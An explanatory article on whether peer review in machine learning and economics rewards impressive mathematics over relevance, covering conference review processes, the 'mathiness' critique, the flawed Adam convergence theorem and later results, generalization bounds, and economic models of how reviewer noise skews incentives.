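# Publication incentives that reward technically impressive formalism over relevance

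## What does it mean to reward formalism over relevance?

Some researchers in machine learning, theoretical computer science and economics complain that peer reviewers give too much credit to impressive mathematics and too little to work that bears on the problem it claims to address. Formalism here means the definitions, equations, theorems and proofs that a paper uses to state or support a claim. Relevance is how much a result helps with the problem that motivates the work. That problem may be practical, such as helping a clinic miss fewer tumours, or theoretical, such as finding out whether a fast algorithm exists, so a paper can be relevant without having an application. Technical difficulty is the skill and effort a result took, considered separately from what the result achieves. Novelty is how much reviewers think a paper's methods, results or ideas differ from earlier work.

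Evaluators who favour difficult mathematics may have good reasons. Someone could have found an easy result years ago, and a problem that capable people have failed to solve for a decade seems more likely to involve something deep. The writer of a theorem also has to list the assumptions, and trained readers can check the steps, whereas gaps in a prose argument are easier to miss. Judging importance is partly forecasting, and reviewers who disagree about what will matter in ten years can still agree on whether a lemma holds. These reasons are compatible with the complaint, since a deep and correct proof can still answer a question that doesn't help with the problem in the paper's introduction.

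### How a conference judges a paper

Machine learning is the study of computer systems that learn from data, and its researchers publish much of their main work at conferences instead of in journals. Two of the largest conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions and 6,552 acceptances, about 27%, for its July 2026 meeting. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 main-track submissions, more than double the number in 2020, and 5,290 acceptances, just under a quarter.

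For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS set a paper deadline of May 6 and promised decisions on September 24. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) limits the main text to nine pages but allows appendices, where long proofs can go. Review is double-blind, so both authors and reviewers are anonymous. Authors pick a contribution type. "Theory" is for papers whose main contribution is analyses and proofs, "Use-Inspired" is for those built around a real-world use, and most papers fall under "General".

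Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, then write assessments in which they score quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall score from 1 to 6, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, reads the reviews and writes a first summary of what the authors need to answer. After the authors reply, the area chair discusses the paper with the reviewers, recommends a decision and goes through it with a senior area chair. The program chairs run the process and can overrule the result. Together, the reviewers and chairs make up the program committee, which decides which submissions a conference accepts.

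An area chair's judgment can outweigh reviewers' scores. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program", and in 2025 the program chairs often accepted papers that an area chair had defended against the reviewers. They also rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found serious problems that the reviewers had missed. ICML likewise expects its area chairs to judge the importance of a submission relative to prior work. A taste for difficult mathematics could therefore influence decisions through a reviewer's scores or through the area chair who weighs them.

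The review form has no separate entry for difficulty, and the closest equivalent is in the guidelines that NeurIPS (2026) issued for each contribution type. For theory papers, correctness comes first, and reviewers should not penalize a paper for lacking experiments. Originality appears under the heading "technical novelty", which covers both new proof techniques and new ways of defining a problem. Significance can come from a new mathematical framework or from progress on a problem that the community already studies. Reviewers should weigh a theorem's assumptions against the novelty of the result and the norms of the existing literature. Use-Inspired papers, by contrast, must address a use case that arises from the needs of people outside the NeurIPS community, not one constructed to show off an interesting method. Under these guidelines, theory papers are judged mostly against other theory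 papers, which is reasonable to the extent that the field has chosen its problems well.

A proof protects better against loose argument when someone reads it. NeurIPS asks reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in them, but does not expect them to verify every line. Reading the appendices is optional for all reviewers. A reviewer can choose "fairly confident" on the confidence scale while stating that they did not check the mathematics carefully.

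Reviewing on this scale is also noisy. The 2025 program chairs wrote that growth had forced them to recruit less experienced people, and that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed critical or silent in private. In the 2026 handbook, the organizers warn area chairs that unfashionable subjects often get unfair treatment, which benefits mainstream approaches. So the organizers believe that reviewers have systematic biases, but the one they name is about fashion and need not involve mathematics.

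### Journals, and what acceptance is worth

A journal has no annual deadline. An editor takes charge of each paper, sends it to reviewers, and can ask for changes before publication. According to the *AE Guide* for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), an "action editor" collects recommendations from three reviewers, then proposes to accept the paper, accept it with minor revision, or reject it. TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria* are whether convincing evidence supports the paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings. If the evidence doesn't support the claims, authors can add evidence or narrow the claims.

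The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), by contrast, tells reviewers that papers describing theoretical results should also discuss their practical utility, which amounts to asking for relevance outright. JMLR also has room for proofs in the body of a paper, but it warns that papers over 35 pages will take longer to review and may fail because too few reviewers are willing to take them. The journal and conference systems overlap, and in October NeurIPS (2026) announced that that year's conference would include presentations of 88 journal papers, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

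Acceptance matters to young researchers' careers because a publication record is the most visible thing they can show an employer. NeurIPS lets authors post their rejected papers publicly, but marks them as rejected and does not count them as its publications. Departments also advertise their successes. Aarhus University's *Major success at ICML 2026 with 13 accepted papers* (2026) calls the acceptances a major research milestone. Such a press release shows that universities prize acceptance at a leading conference, but it isn't evidence that they prize difficult mathematics. Still, because about three in four submissions are rejected, authors have good reason to guess what reviewers like.

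### Agent foundations and the alignment forums

Agent foundations is research that uses mathematics and philosophy to study idealized agents, with the aim of making advanced AI safe. An agent here is a mind that tries to bring about what it wants. The field is part of AI alignment, the wider effort to get AI systems to pursue the ends that people intend. The Alignment Forum's *Agent Foundations* lists open questions, including how a mind can reason about itself when a full picture of itself would have to include that picture, and how it can ensure that a smarter successor keeps its goals if it cannot predict what the successor will think. Even a simple goal causes problems. If a designer tells a machine to maximize the number of diamond atoms and defines the term in classical physics, the goal may no longer refer to anything once the machine discovers quantum mechanics. Some researchers believe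 that alignment requires an answer to such questions, while others prefer more prosaic approaches. Getting from a theorem about idealized agents to a working AI system takes many steps, so work in this field depends heavily on its relevance argument, the stated reasons why a theorem's assumptions and conclusion bear on the real problem.

The alignment forums are LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers post work that readers vote and comment on. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well, and the team that now runs it launched the Alignment Forum in 2018. The Alignment Forum is much more selective. Only about 50 to 100 members could post there without review as of 2021, according to its guide *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong, and everything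 new on the Alignment Forum automatically appears on LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*. Votes raise or lower a post's score, called karma. LessWrong encourages readers to vote up what they want to see more of, and gives stronger votes to users who have earned more karma. The forum's organizers described this distributed rating as a kind of peer review and thought it more promising than journals or conferences for such a young field, though voting can create its own pressures. The boundary with academic publishing is also becoming less sharp, since a new peer-reviewed Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers in 2026.

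### Three claims that complaints run together

Someone who complains that a field rewards formalism is usually claiming that evaluators give credit for difficulty itself, that this changes what researchers choose to work on, and that the change does harm. Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for the others.

Testing whether reviewers give credit for difficulty itself requires holding the achievement fixed, since papers full of theorems might be accepted more often because they are better. One could randomly assign reviewers either a short or a laborious proof of the same result, or the same paper with or without a layer of notation that adds nothing. This is feasible in principle, as NeurIPS already runs randomized experiments on its own reviewing, with approval from an ethics board. The text of reviews could supply weaker evidence, such as a reviewer granting that a result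 is important but marking it down because the proof was short.

Extra credit for formalism can change what gets published without changing what researchers choose to work on. Suppose that researchers submit 500 heavily mathematical papers and 500 plain ones of equal worth, and that a conference accepts 30% of the mathematical papers and 20% of the plain ones. The program will have 150 mathematical papers and 100 plain ones, so it will be 60% mathematical even though the submissions were evenly split. Showing that incentives changed researchers' choices would require evidence about those choices, such as what a group worked on before and after a venue changed its rules, or whether researchers switch topics once a permanent post eases the pressure to publish. Interviews would help a little, though people do not always know why they picked a subject, and those who enjoy hard mathematics may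 have joined a mathematical field for that reason.

Harm is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires estimating what the same researchers would otherwise have done and whether that would have been more useful. Citations can't settle this, since they come largely from the community whose taste is in question. A lack of current uses can't settle it either, because mathematics sometimes becomes useful much later. Number theory, for example, had few applications until cryptographers built on it in the 1970s. Any real benefits of formalism, such as errors that a proof exposed, also have to be weighed against the harm. Better evidence would be an important question that stayed open for years while a tidier, related one attracted many papers, along with some reason to think the neglected question was tractable. Even then, the cause might not be reviewer bias, since researchers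 could have drifted towards elegant problems simply because they like them.

### Two faults in the papers themselves

Critics of formalism also have two different faults in mind. One is decorative mathematics, which adds nothing to the paper's argument. For example, a team might build a spam filter from a neural network and show in tests that it catches more spam than its rivals. Their paper might also include a theorem that the training procedure always finds the best solution if the error function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms to get stuck in. The network's error function is not convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the case for the filter would be just as strong without the theorem. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, 2018) criticized such spurious theorems, which lend a paper authority without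 supporting its main claims.

The other fault is sound mathematics about a question that does not bear on the motivating problem. A researcher who wants to help hospitals allocate scarce beds might prove which rule is best when patients arrive in random order and each stays exactly one night. The proof is correct, new and difficult. None of it is padding, and without the theorem there would be no paper. But the hospitals struggle because emergencies come in clusters and some patients stay for weeks, and the rule does not help with either.

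A careful reader can spot decorative mathematics from the paper alone by asking which claims would fail without the theorem. To spot the bed-allocation fault, a reader has to know about hospitals, and a reviewer chosen for skill in proofs may not. If every earlier paper also assumed one-night stays, checking the paper against the norms of the literature will not reveal the fault either.

However, an unrealistic assumption does not by itself make a theorem irrelevant. Suppose the same researcher had proved that no rule performs well even when arrivals are random and every stay lasts one night. A hospital looking for a rule that performs well under every pattern of arrivals and stays would then know that none exists, because such a rule would also have to work in this simple case.

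## When is the mathematics in a machine learning paper gratuitous?

Mathematics in a machine learning paper is gratuitous when the paper's argument doesn't need it. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed gratuitous mathematics among four bad habits they thought were spreading in their field. The others were presenting speculation as explanation, failing to work out which change to a system had improved it, and giving technical ideas misleading names. They called the mathematical habit mathiness, meaning mathematics mixed with prose so loosely that the formal part seems to support claims it does not.

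### Mathiness in economics

The term "mathiness" comes from Romer (2015), who criticized his own field, economics, in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*. He argued that good theory ties its words closely to its symbols, while mathiness leaves room for their meanings to differ. Suppose a paper defines "trust" as the share of questions on which two computer programs agree, proves that trust rises with training, and concludes that people will come to trust the programs. The theorem may be correct, but the conclusion depends on the everyday meaning of "trust", which the proof never uses.

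Romer thought that mathiness let academic politics pass for science, and that it could drive out real science. The argument comes from the economics of used cars. If buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one, they won't pay a good car's price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Mathiness takes little effort to produce, and if readers can't distinguish it from careful theory, careful theorists get no reward for the extra work. In Noahpinion's *paul romer on mathiness* (2015), the economist Noah Smith quotes Romer recalling that theorists once took pride in clarity, though one person's memory is weak evidence of a decline.

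Economists who accept the idea of mathiness still disagree about which work it describes. In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, Brad DeLong discusses Romer's view that work by Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman was a canonical example. Romer was following a critique by Per Krusell and Tony Smith, which DeLong thought was the mathy one. If experts can't agree on which side is misusing algebra, Romer is probably right that readers have trouble telling, and calling a paper mathy does little to settle whether its mathematics is misused.

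### What it looks like in machine learning

Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced postdoc told him that his paper needed more equations. Without defending the system, the postdoc described how equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's technical depth, even when they are hard to decipher. This was one experienced author's belief about reviewers, but experimenters have also tested directly whether equations impress readers.

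The most obvious kind of mathiness is the spurious theorem, and Steinhardt admitted to something similar in one of his own papers. It discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains", a kind of random process that has some chance at each step of moving independently of its earlier states. He and Lipton wrote that the discussion had limited relevance to the paper's proposed algorithm but might give readers a sense of theoretical depth.

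Other claims are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. Training a neural network is like walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the network's error, and a walker could get stuck in a valley that isn't the deepest one. One paper argued that such valleys are not the main difficulty, partly because of a result from statistical physics about random landscapes. It stated that in high dimensions, all the valleys are likely to be almost as deep as the deepest. Lipton and Steinhardt couldn't tell whether this meant that the difference in depth vanishes as the number of dimensions grows or, as was their best guess, that it is just small for typical settings. Only the first would justify expecting the problem to disappear in larger and larger networks. They didn't dismiss the whole paper, since its broader point was clearer and came with experiments.

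Authors also cite real theorems that have little to do with their argument. A common choice is the "no free lunch" theorem, which roughly states that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Some authors cite it to justify methods without guarantees. But the theorem doesn't rule out guarantees for the problems people actually have, which are far from a random sample of all possible problems.

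Lipton and Steinhardt took most of their examples from their own work and from established researchers, because they didn't want to embarrass students who couldn't easily reply. The examples are therefore not a representative sample of the field. They cited the paper introducing Adam, a popular training method, as evidence of how ubiquitous the problem is, but one famous paper can't show that, and they gave no count of how many papers contain spurious theorems.

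### Possible causes, and objections

Lipton and Steinhardt were similarly careful about causes, and labelled that whole part of their paper speculation. They suggested that rapid growth had left the field with too few experienced reviewers, and that inexperienced ones may be easier to fool with a spurious theorem. Overworked reviewers may fall back on a checklist. Researchers with strong results may feel free to argue carelessly, and reviewers may feel they have to accept the paper anyway. They also blamed attention from journalists and investors, but few journalists read theorems, so this explains catchy names for algorithms much better than it explains theorems.

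Readers of their drafts raised several objections. One compared research to stochastic gradient descent, a training method that takes many quick, noisy steps instead of fewer exact ones and usually finishes sooner. A field that tolerates messy papers may likewise learn faster. For instance, a breakthrough paper on image recognition combined several techniques without testing each separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the results were so significant and the experiments so expensive that waiting might not have been worth it. Strict standards might also keep out original ideas, or slow publication to the pace of economics, where one paper can take years. And perhaps people with new ideas can leave others to tidy them up.

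Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that these points had force. They replied that most of their suggestions would take only a few days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should break the rules if an idea can't be shared otherwise. The objection about speed is also a much better excuse for missing experiments than for unnecessary theorems, because skipping an experiment saves time while adding a theorem takes time.

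### The Adam theorem

The Adam paper is the example in which it is easiest to check what the mathematics contributed. To train a network, a computer repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in whatever direction reduces the error. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter $x$ in proportion to the slope $g_t$ of the error at step $t$. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for each parameter, one of recent slopes and one of their squares:

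$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Leaving aside some small corrections, the update is then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ keeps the steps about equally long whether the slopes are steep or shallow. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly the averages forget. Kingma and Ba recommended 0.9 and 0.999.

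Their theorem concerns a game in which the algorithm picks a point $x_t$, then learns the loss function $f_t$ for that round. Its regret after $T$ rounds is how much more it has lost than the best single point would have lost:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)$$

Kingma and Ba assumed that every loss is convex, that the slopes and the distances between points stay within limits, that the step size shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, and that $\beta_1$ decays over time. They concluded that under these conditions regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so average regret $R(T)/T$ falls towards zero. In the long run, Adam would do about as well per round as the best fixed point.

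The error of a neural network is not convex, so this guarantee didn't cover the paper's most important use. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that their analysis "does not apply to non-convex problems" and wrote that Adam often did better than other methods on such problems anyway. The theorem was relevant to one experiment, which used logistic regression, a simpler model with a convex error, and shrank the step size as the theorem requires. Lipton and Steinhardt criticized the theorem only mildly, calling it "perhaps unnecessary" in an applied paper about non-convex problems.

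It was also false. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, traced the mistake to an assumption that Adam's effective step size, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never increases. But $v_t$ can shrink after a steep slope has passed, which lengthens the steps again. Their simplest counterexample has one parameter, $x$, confined to the interval from −1 to 1, and the losses $3x$, $-x$, $-x$ repeating forever. The three losses add up to $x$, so the best fixed point is −1. They set $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+3^2) = 0.1$. When the running average has settled into its cycle and $x$ is away from the ends of the interval, the moves are approximately as follows, where $\alpha$ is the current step size.

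| Loss | Slope | Gradient descent moves $x$ by | $v_t$ | Adam moves $x$ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 3 | $-3\alpha$ | 8.21 | $-1.05\alpha$ |
| $-x$ | −1 | $+\alpha$ | 1.72 | $+0.76\alpha$ |
| $-x$ | −1 | $+\alpha$ | 1.07 | $+0.97\alpha$ |
| Total | | $-\alpha$ | | $+0.68\alpha$ |

Gradient descent drifts towards −1, the correct answer. Adam shrinks the one large, informative slope to about the size of each of the two misleading ones, which together outweigh it, so Adam drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval. Staying at −1 would give a total loss of −1 every three steps, while Adam's total is at least +1, so its regret grows by at least 2 every three steps and its average regret never reaches zero.

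However, nobody trains networks with $\beta_2 = 0.1$. With the recommended $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ barely changes from step to step, and Adam correctly drifts to −1 on this same sequence. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, including the usual ones, some convex problem makes Adam fail. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$, they used a loss of $1010x$ once every 101 steps and $-10x$ the rest of the time, and Adam again went to the wrong end. They said this might matter outside toy problems because researchers had seen Adam struggle when only a few batches of data produced large, informative slopes.

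### What later theorems added

In that proof, Reddi and colleagues fix the settings first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge, whereas someone training a network starts with a problem and tunes the settings to it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, proved that for a fixed problem, Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is large enough for that problem and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. Their result covers non-convex problems, but converging here means reaching or getting close to points where the slope is zero, which may not have the lowest error. The two results are consistent because the required $\beta_2$ depends on the problem, and no single value works for all of them.

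An earlier positive result shows how far a correct theorem can be from practice. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (Défossez, Bottou and colleagues, 2020) also covers smooth non-convex problems, assuming bounded gradients. Its best rate over $N$ steps comes from setting $\beta_2 = 1 - 1/N$, which is 0.999999 for a million steps, well above the usual value. The bound also gets worse as $\beta_1$ increases, even though a substantial $\beta_1$ helps in practice. Défossez and colleagues noted this mismatch themselves.

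Heilman and Mohanty (2026) generalized the negative result in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They showed that for every fixed choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, Adam fails on some three-step sequence with slopes $2+\delta$, −1 and −1, where $\delta$ is a small positive number that depends on the settings. By their formulas, Adam with the recommended settings of 0.9 and 0.999 moves in the wrong direction only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. The average regret is $2\delta/3$ per step, which is then less than 0.00004. The theorem answers a question that Reddi and colleagues left open, but someone training a network with these settings has little reason to worry about this sequence.

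Practitioners mostly kept using Adam. Reddi and colleagues proposed a repaired version, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest $v_t$ so far so that the steps can't lengthen again. Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a mistake in AMSGrad's proof too and offered fixes. Heilman and Mohanty note that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though AMSGrad has better guarantees, and report nearly 250,000 citations of the original Adam paper. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, gave Reddi and colleagues a best-paper award in 2018 and the Adam paper its Test of Time award in 2025.

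Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) write in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* that a close variant, AdamW, has been the standard choice for training most large language models. Muon is now a serious rival and can outperform AdamW in pretraining, the first and longest stage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers switched to Muon for pretraining, though AdamW usually still handles some of the parameters. Better guarantees don't explain the switch, since Heilman and Mohanty's failure result also applies to Muon.

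In the worst case, Adam fails on easy convex problems, yet it went on to train much of modern AI. This weakens the defence of the original theorem as a sanity check, which assumes that a method that fails on easy convex problems is unlikely to work on hard ones. A better defence is that the theorem was useful to later theorists, though it did very little for the paper it appeared in, because stating the claim formally made it possible to find the error. Reddi and colleagues could point to a faulty step, reuse much of the surrounding analysis for AMSGrad, and explain why a large $\beta_2$ is advisable. Nobody could have refuted a vague assurance that Adam tends to settle down.

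### Correct theorems that predict poorly

A theorem can also be correct and the whole point of its paper, but a bad guide to what it describes. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on generalization, which is how well a trained model performs on data it hasn't seen. Theorists prove generalization bounds, which guarantee that the error on new data will stay below a limit calculated from things like the size of the network's weights.

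Many of these limits are too high to be informative. For example, a guarantee that a classifier will mislabel at most 250% of images is true of every classifier. Theorists call such bounds vacuous, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) explains that classical bounds become vacuous for networks with far more parameters than training examples. A vacuous bound might still be useful for comparing networks if those with lower bounds generalized better.

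In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image-recognition networks. They varied seven choices, including depth, batch size and learning rate (the size of the training steps), and trained every network to the same training loss. They then calculated 40 measures for each network, some based on bounds and others on experimental hunches. They scored each measure on how closely its ranking of the networks matched their ranking by generalization gap, the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. A score of 1 meant perfect agreement, 0 no relationship, and −1 the reverse order.

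A raw score of this kind can make a measure look better than it is. A measure that used only a network's depth, and guessed randomly between networks of equal depth, would have scored 0.362, because depth is related to generalization. Jiang and colleagues therefore also changed one choice at a time and averaged the results across all seven choices, which cut the depth measure's score to 0.11.

Many measures based on the size of the weights ranked networks in the wrong order. A bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input had a very strong negative correlation with generalization. The underlying theorem can still be true, because an upper bound can rise while the quantity it limits falls. Measures of sharpness, which is how quickly the error rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall. Some of these also came from theory, specifically the PAC-Bayes approach, which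 bounds the average error of a random collection of networks.

A follow-up study, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), argued that a satisfactory theory should supply a measure that predicts reasonably well across the whole range of experimental settings, not just on average. By that standard, no existing measure was better than a coin flip at predicting which way generalization would change. Most could predict the effect of more training data, but all struggled with changes to a network's width and depth.

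Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, made small changes to training that barely affected a network's error on new data. One popular measure, the path norm, started near 100,000 under one training method and fell steadily as they added training data. Switching to Adam at the same learning rate lowered it to around 0.1 and made it rise and fall erratically, and cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised it above 100,000 again. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but gave almost identical values for three sets of images that differ a lot in difficulty.

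Zhang and Louis did find a bound that ranked the three sets of images correctly and came close to the actual error. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. Because it doesn't account for how the network was trained, it can't help anyone choose a training method. Still, its success is a reason to test bounds rather than dismiss them all.

These tests establish that a reviewer can check the proof of a bound line by line without learning whether the bound tracks generalization. They don't establish whether publication incentives explain the weaker bounds, because none of them compares the reviews of papers whose bounds predict generalization well with the reviews of papers whose bounds predict it poorly. Theorists may simply have proved what they could with the tools they had.

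### The opposite complaint

Some researchers thought machine learning needed more theory. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at the 2017 NeurIPS conference for a ten-year-old paper, Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017) and complained that researchers didn't understand why their methods worked.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventing new methods is a goal in its own right and that engineers have almost always built things before theorists understood them. He also compared sticking to well-understood methods with looking for lost car keys under a streetlight. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on the theory blog Windows on Theory, discusses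 this objection. The streetlight analogy fits the Adam theorem, which covers convex problems because theorists knew how to analyse them.

But Rahimi asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would let researchers share what they had learned, and wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "Math for math's sake won't help." He was thinking of newcomers, to whom an expert's choices look like magic. Recht (2017) added in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that he and Rahimi had meant "alchemy" as a name for methods that produce practical results, not as an insult. Lipton and Steinhardt thanked Rahimi for comments on their draft the following year, and the two complaints don't really conflict, because a field can have both too many theorems that explain nothing and too few explanations.

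The sources conflict more over what reviewers reward. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, said that a paper was more likely to be published if it beat a benchmark (a standard test) than if it helped explain how the software works (Bownds, 2018). If so, the strongest pressure on most authors was to produce better scores. The postdoc's advice could still be sound, because an author with a good score might add equations to make a simple method look deeper, which is roughly what Lipton and Steinhardt feared.

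Theorists are still trying to understand deep learning. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), which pursues tighter generalization bounds, cites *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper from the same year by Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues.

### Would anyone rely on it?

Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make a prediction or to get a system to work. If not, the theorem may be there to please reviewers.

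The original Adam theorem fails this test for neural networks. Someone choosing a training method in 2015 had good reason to rely on Kingma and Ba's experiments but no reason to rely on their regret bound. The counterexample does better because it gives a specific warning about short memory combined with rare, large slopes. The 2026 convergence result does better still because it implies that people who train on smaller batches of data should raise $\beta_2$. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of settings on each of two image-recognition tasks and found good and bad regions roughly where their theory predicted. They also cite studies of language models in which following this advice improved training.

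Generalization bounds give mixed results. Choosing between networks with the layer-stretching bound would often have been worse than guessing. The random-weights bound that Zhang and Louis favour predicts reasonably well which set of images will be harder to learn, but it is useless for choosing a learning rate. Authors applying the test therefore need to say which prediction they mean.

The test doesn't exclude abstract work, since people can rely on an impossibility proof to decide when to stop looking. It is harder on early steps in a long project, where a theorem's only immediate use may be to help prove the next one. Authors also have an obvious motive to answer yes, so a reviewer might do better to ask them for one prediction that follows from the theorem and that they haven't already checked.

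## Why would reviewers who care about importance end up rewarding difficulty?

Reviewers who want important papers can still give most of their credit to difficult ones. Economists have described several ways this could happen, few of which require anyone to be vain or dishonest. Most of these explanations are models, which show how a preference for difficulty could arise but don't establish that it has.

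### Difficulty is easier to judge than importance

A reviewer who works through a proof can tell roughly how hard it was to find. They know which steps are routine, whether the usual tools would have failed, and how long other people were stuck. The proof's importance is harder to judge, because the judgment is partly a forecast.

Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose that papers vary in importance and in difficulty, that each quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the two are unrelated. The reviewer gets only an impression of each, which equals the true value plus a random error. The error has a variance of 3 for importance and 1/3 for difficulty. The reviewer's best estimate is then

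$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{variance of the quality}}{\text{variance of the quality} + \text{variance of the error}} \times \text{impression}$$

The multiplier is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25 for importance and 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75 for difficulty. If a paper seems two points more important than average, the reviewer should guess that it is half a point more important, because most papers that seem that important owe much of their apparent importance to an error in their favor. If it seems two points more difficult than average, the reviewer should guess that it is one and a half points more difficult.

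If the reviewer values importance twice as much as difficulty, an extra point of apparent importance adds 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the paper's score, while an extra point of apparent difficulty adds 0.75. Apparent importance would have the larger effect only if the reviewer valued importance more than three times as much as difficulty.

This can lead the reviewer to rank papers in the wrong order by their own values. A paper that is truly one point above average in importance and average in difficulty is worth 2 to this reviewer, and a paper that is average in importance and one point above average in difficulty is worth 1. But the important paper scores 0.5 on average and the difficult one 0.75. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the difficult paper scores higher about 57% of the time. The reviewer is still weighing the evidence correctly, because any other multipliers would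 make their estimates less accurate across all papers.

More independent reviewers would help. With three, the errors in the average impression have variances of 1 for importance and 1/9 for difficulty, so the multipliers rise to 0.5 and 0.9. If importance is valued twice as much as difficulty, it now gets slightly more weight, 1.0 against 0.9. So if noise is the problem, difficulty should lose some of its advantage when a venue collects more independent reviews. It won't if reviewers share the same mistaken ideas about what matters, because averaging can't remove an error that everyone makes. Experimenters have measured how often reviewers disagree about a paper, but we can't tell from disagreement over a final score whether importance was the part they found hard to judge.

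### Authors put their effort where it counts

Reviewers' choices also affect which papers get written, because authors who know how reviewers choose will write different papers. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. If the employer pays generously for what it can measure, the worker neglects the rest. For example, teachers who are paid for test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on encouraging curiosity. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer can sometimes do better with weak rewards, or even a flat salary, than with strong rewards for the measurable task.

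The same made-up reviewer can illustrate this. Suppose an author has one year for a paper, that each quality grows with the square root of the time spent on it, and that the author wants the highest expected score. If $t$ is the share of the year that goes into making the paper important, the author maximizes

$$0.5\sqrt{t} + 0.75\sqrt{1-t}$$

and the best choice is $t = 4/13$, or about 31%. The reviewer, who values importance twice as much as difficulty, would have wanted the author to maximize $2\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{1-t}$, which requires spending 80% of the year on importance. By the reviewer's standards, the paper the author actually writes is worth about 13% less than the best one they could have written.

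A venue could get authors back to 80% by counting apparent importance twice as heavily as apparent difficulty. But it would then choose less well among the papers in front of it, because it would be giving too much weight to an unreliable impression of importance. A program committee has little reason to accept worse choices, since the work behind its submissions is already done. The benefit comes later, and only if authors believe that future committees will follow the same rule.

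### How a standard can drift

In both illustrations, the reviewer's values stay fixed. In *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, Ellison (2002) tried to explain how a field's standards could change over decades without anyone intending it. Economics papers had been getting longer and going through many more revisions. At *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, the average time from submission to final resubmission rose from 9.3 months in 1975 to 26.3 in 1999. In computer science, the average article in the *Journal of the ACM* also grew, from 12 pages to 29.

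Ellison's theory gives every paper two kinds of quality, $q$ and $r$. The importance of the main ideas is $q$, which Ellison thinks of as what he would take from the paper to teach a graduate course. Everything that authors can improve in revision is $r$, such as more general theorems, extensions, extra checks, discussion of earlier work and clearer writing. This isn't the same as technical difficulty, though in a theory paper greater generality and more extensions usually mean more mathematics. A paper deserves publication if

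$$\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r \ge z$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight the field puts on ideas and $z$ is the bar. Authors first spend time on the idea, which fixes $q$, and can then use what is left of their time to raise $r$. The journal has room for a fixed fraction of papers.

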